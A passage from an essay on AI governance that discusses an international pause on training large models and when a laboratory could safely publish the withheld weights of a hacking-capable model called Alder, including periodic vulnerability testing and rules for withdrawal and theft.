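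Finke's recommended agreement combines several of these conditions. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This is a practical way to start before anyone knows what safety requires. However, a country that wanted the pause to end could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of members could be enough to move to the next phase, which would make it harder for one country to do this.

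### When could the laboratory publish Alder?

Finke's conditions apply to training limits, and releasing withheld weights needs a separate decision. If governments raise a training limit too early, they can lower it again, though they can't undo whatever developers trained in between. If Alder's weights are released too early, governments can't reverse the release.

The two decisions can also use different kinds of evidence. Finke considers restricting AI systems by what they can do, which would remove the need for an exit date, but does not yet see a definition of capability that developers couldn't evade. This is a serious problem for a training limit, because a government must decide before the model exists. Alder already exists, so testers can spend months trying to bring out its worst abilities.

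A public institute could measure defenders' readiness fairly directly for a model such as Alder, whose main danger is hacking. Every six months, it would run Alder, with its refusals removed, against the current versions of widely used browsers, operating systems and industrial software. If it found 400 serious flaws in the first test and 15 two years later, Alder would have lost most of its use to attackers, at least against computers with up-to-date software. The institute would also have to estimate how many hospitals and factories still ran old versions, and repeat the test after giving Alder the best post-training the pause allowed. There would be no equivalent test for a model whose main danger is biological.

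The end of the pause would offer another opportunity to publish Alder. Once developers could train large models again, some would soon match Alder and perhaps publish their models, so releasing Alder would add less each month. Publishing it some time after the training limit rose would be safer than publishing it just before. Publishing it during the pause could end the pause early, because a country outside the agreement would gain a near-frontier model to build on, and that might be the kind of extraordinary event that lets members withdraw.

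Withdrawal and theft need their own rules. A country that left the agreement could let its laboratories publish everything they had withheld. Members could agree that the duty to withhold continues after withdrawal, though only concern for its reputation might make the country comply. If spies or criminals stole Alder, keeping it from ordinary defenders would do more harm than good. The laboratory should then immediately give many more defenders hosted access, without publishing the weights.

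A deadline for review would also protect open-weight developers from a temporary restriction that nobody bothers to lift. Governments could let the order to withhold Alder expire after two years unless the institute published new test results that justified renewing it.
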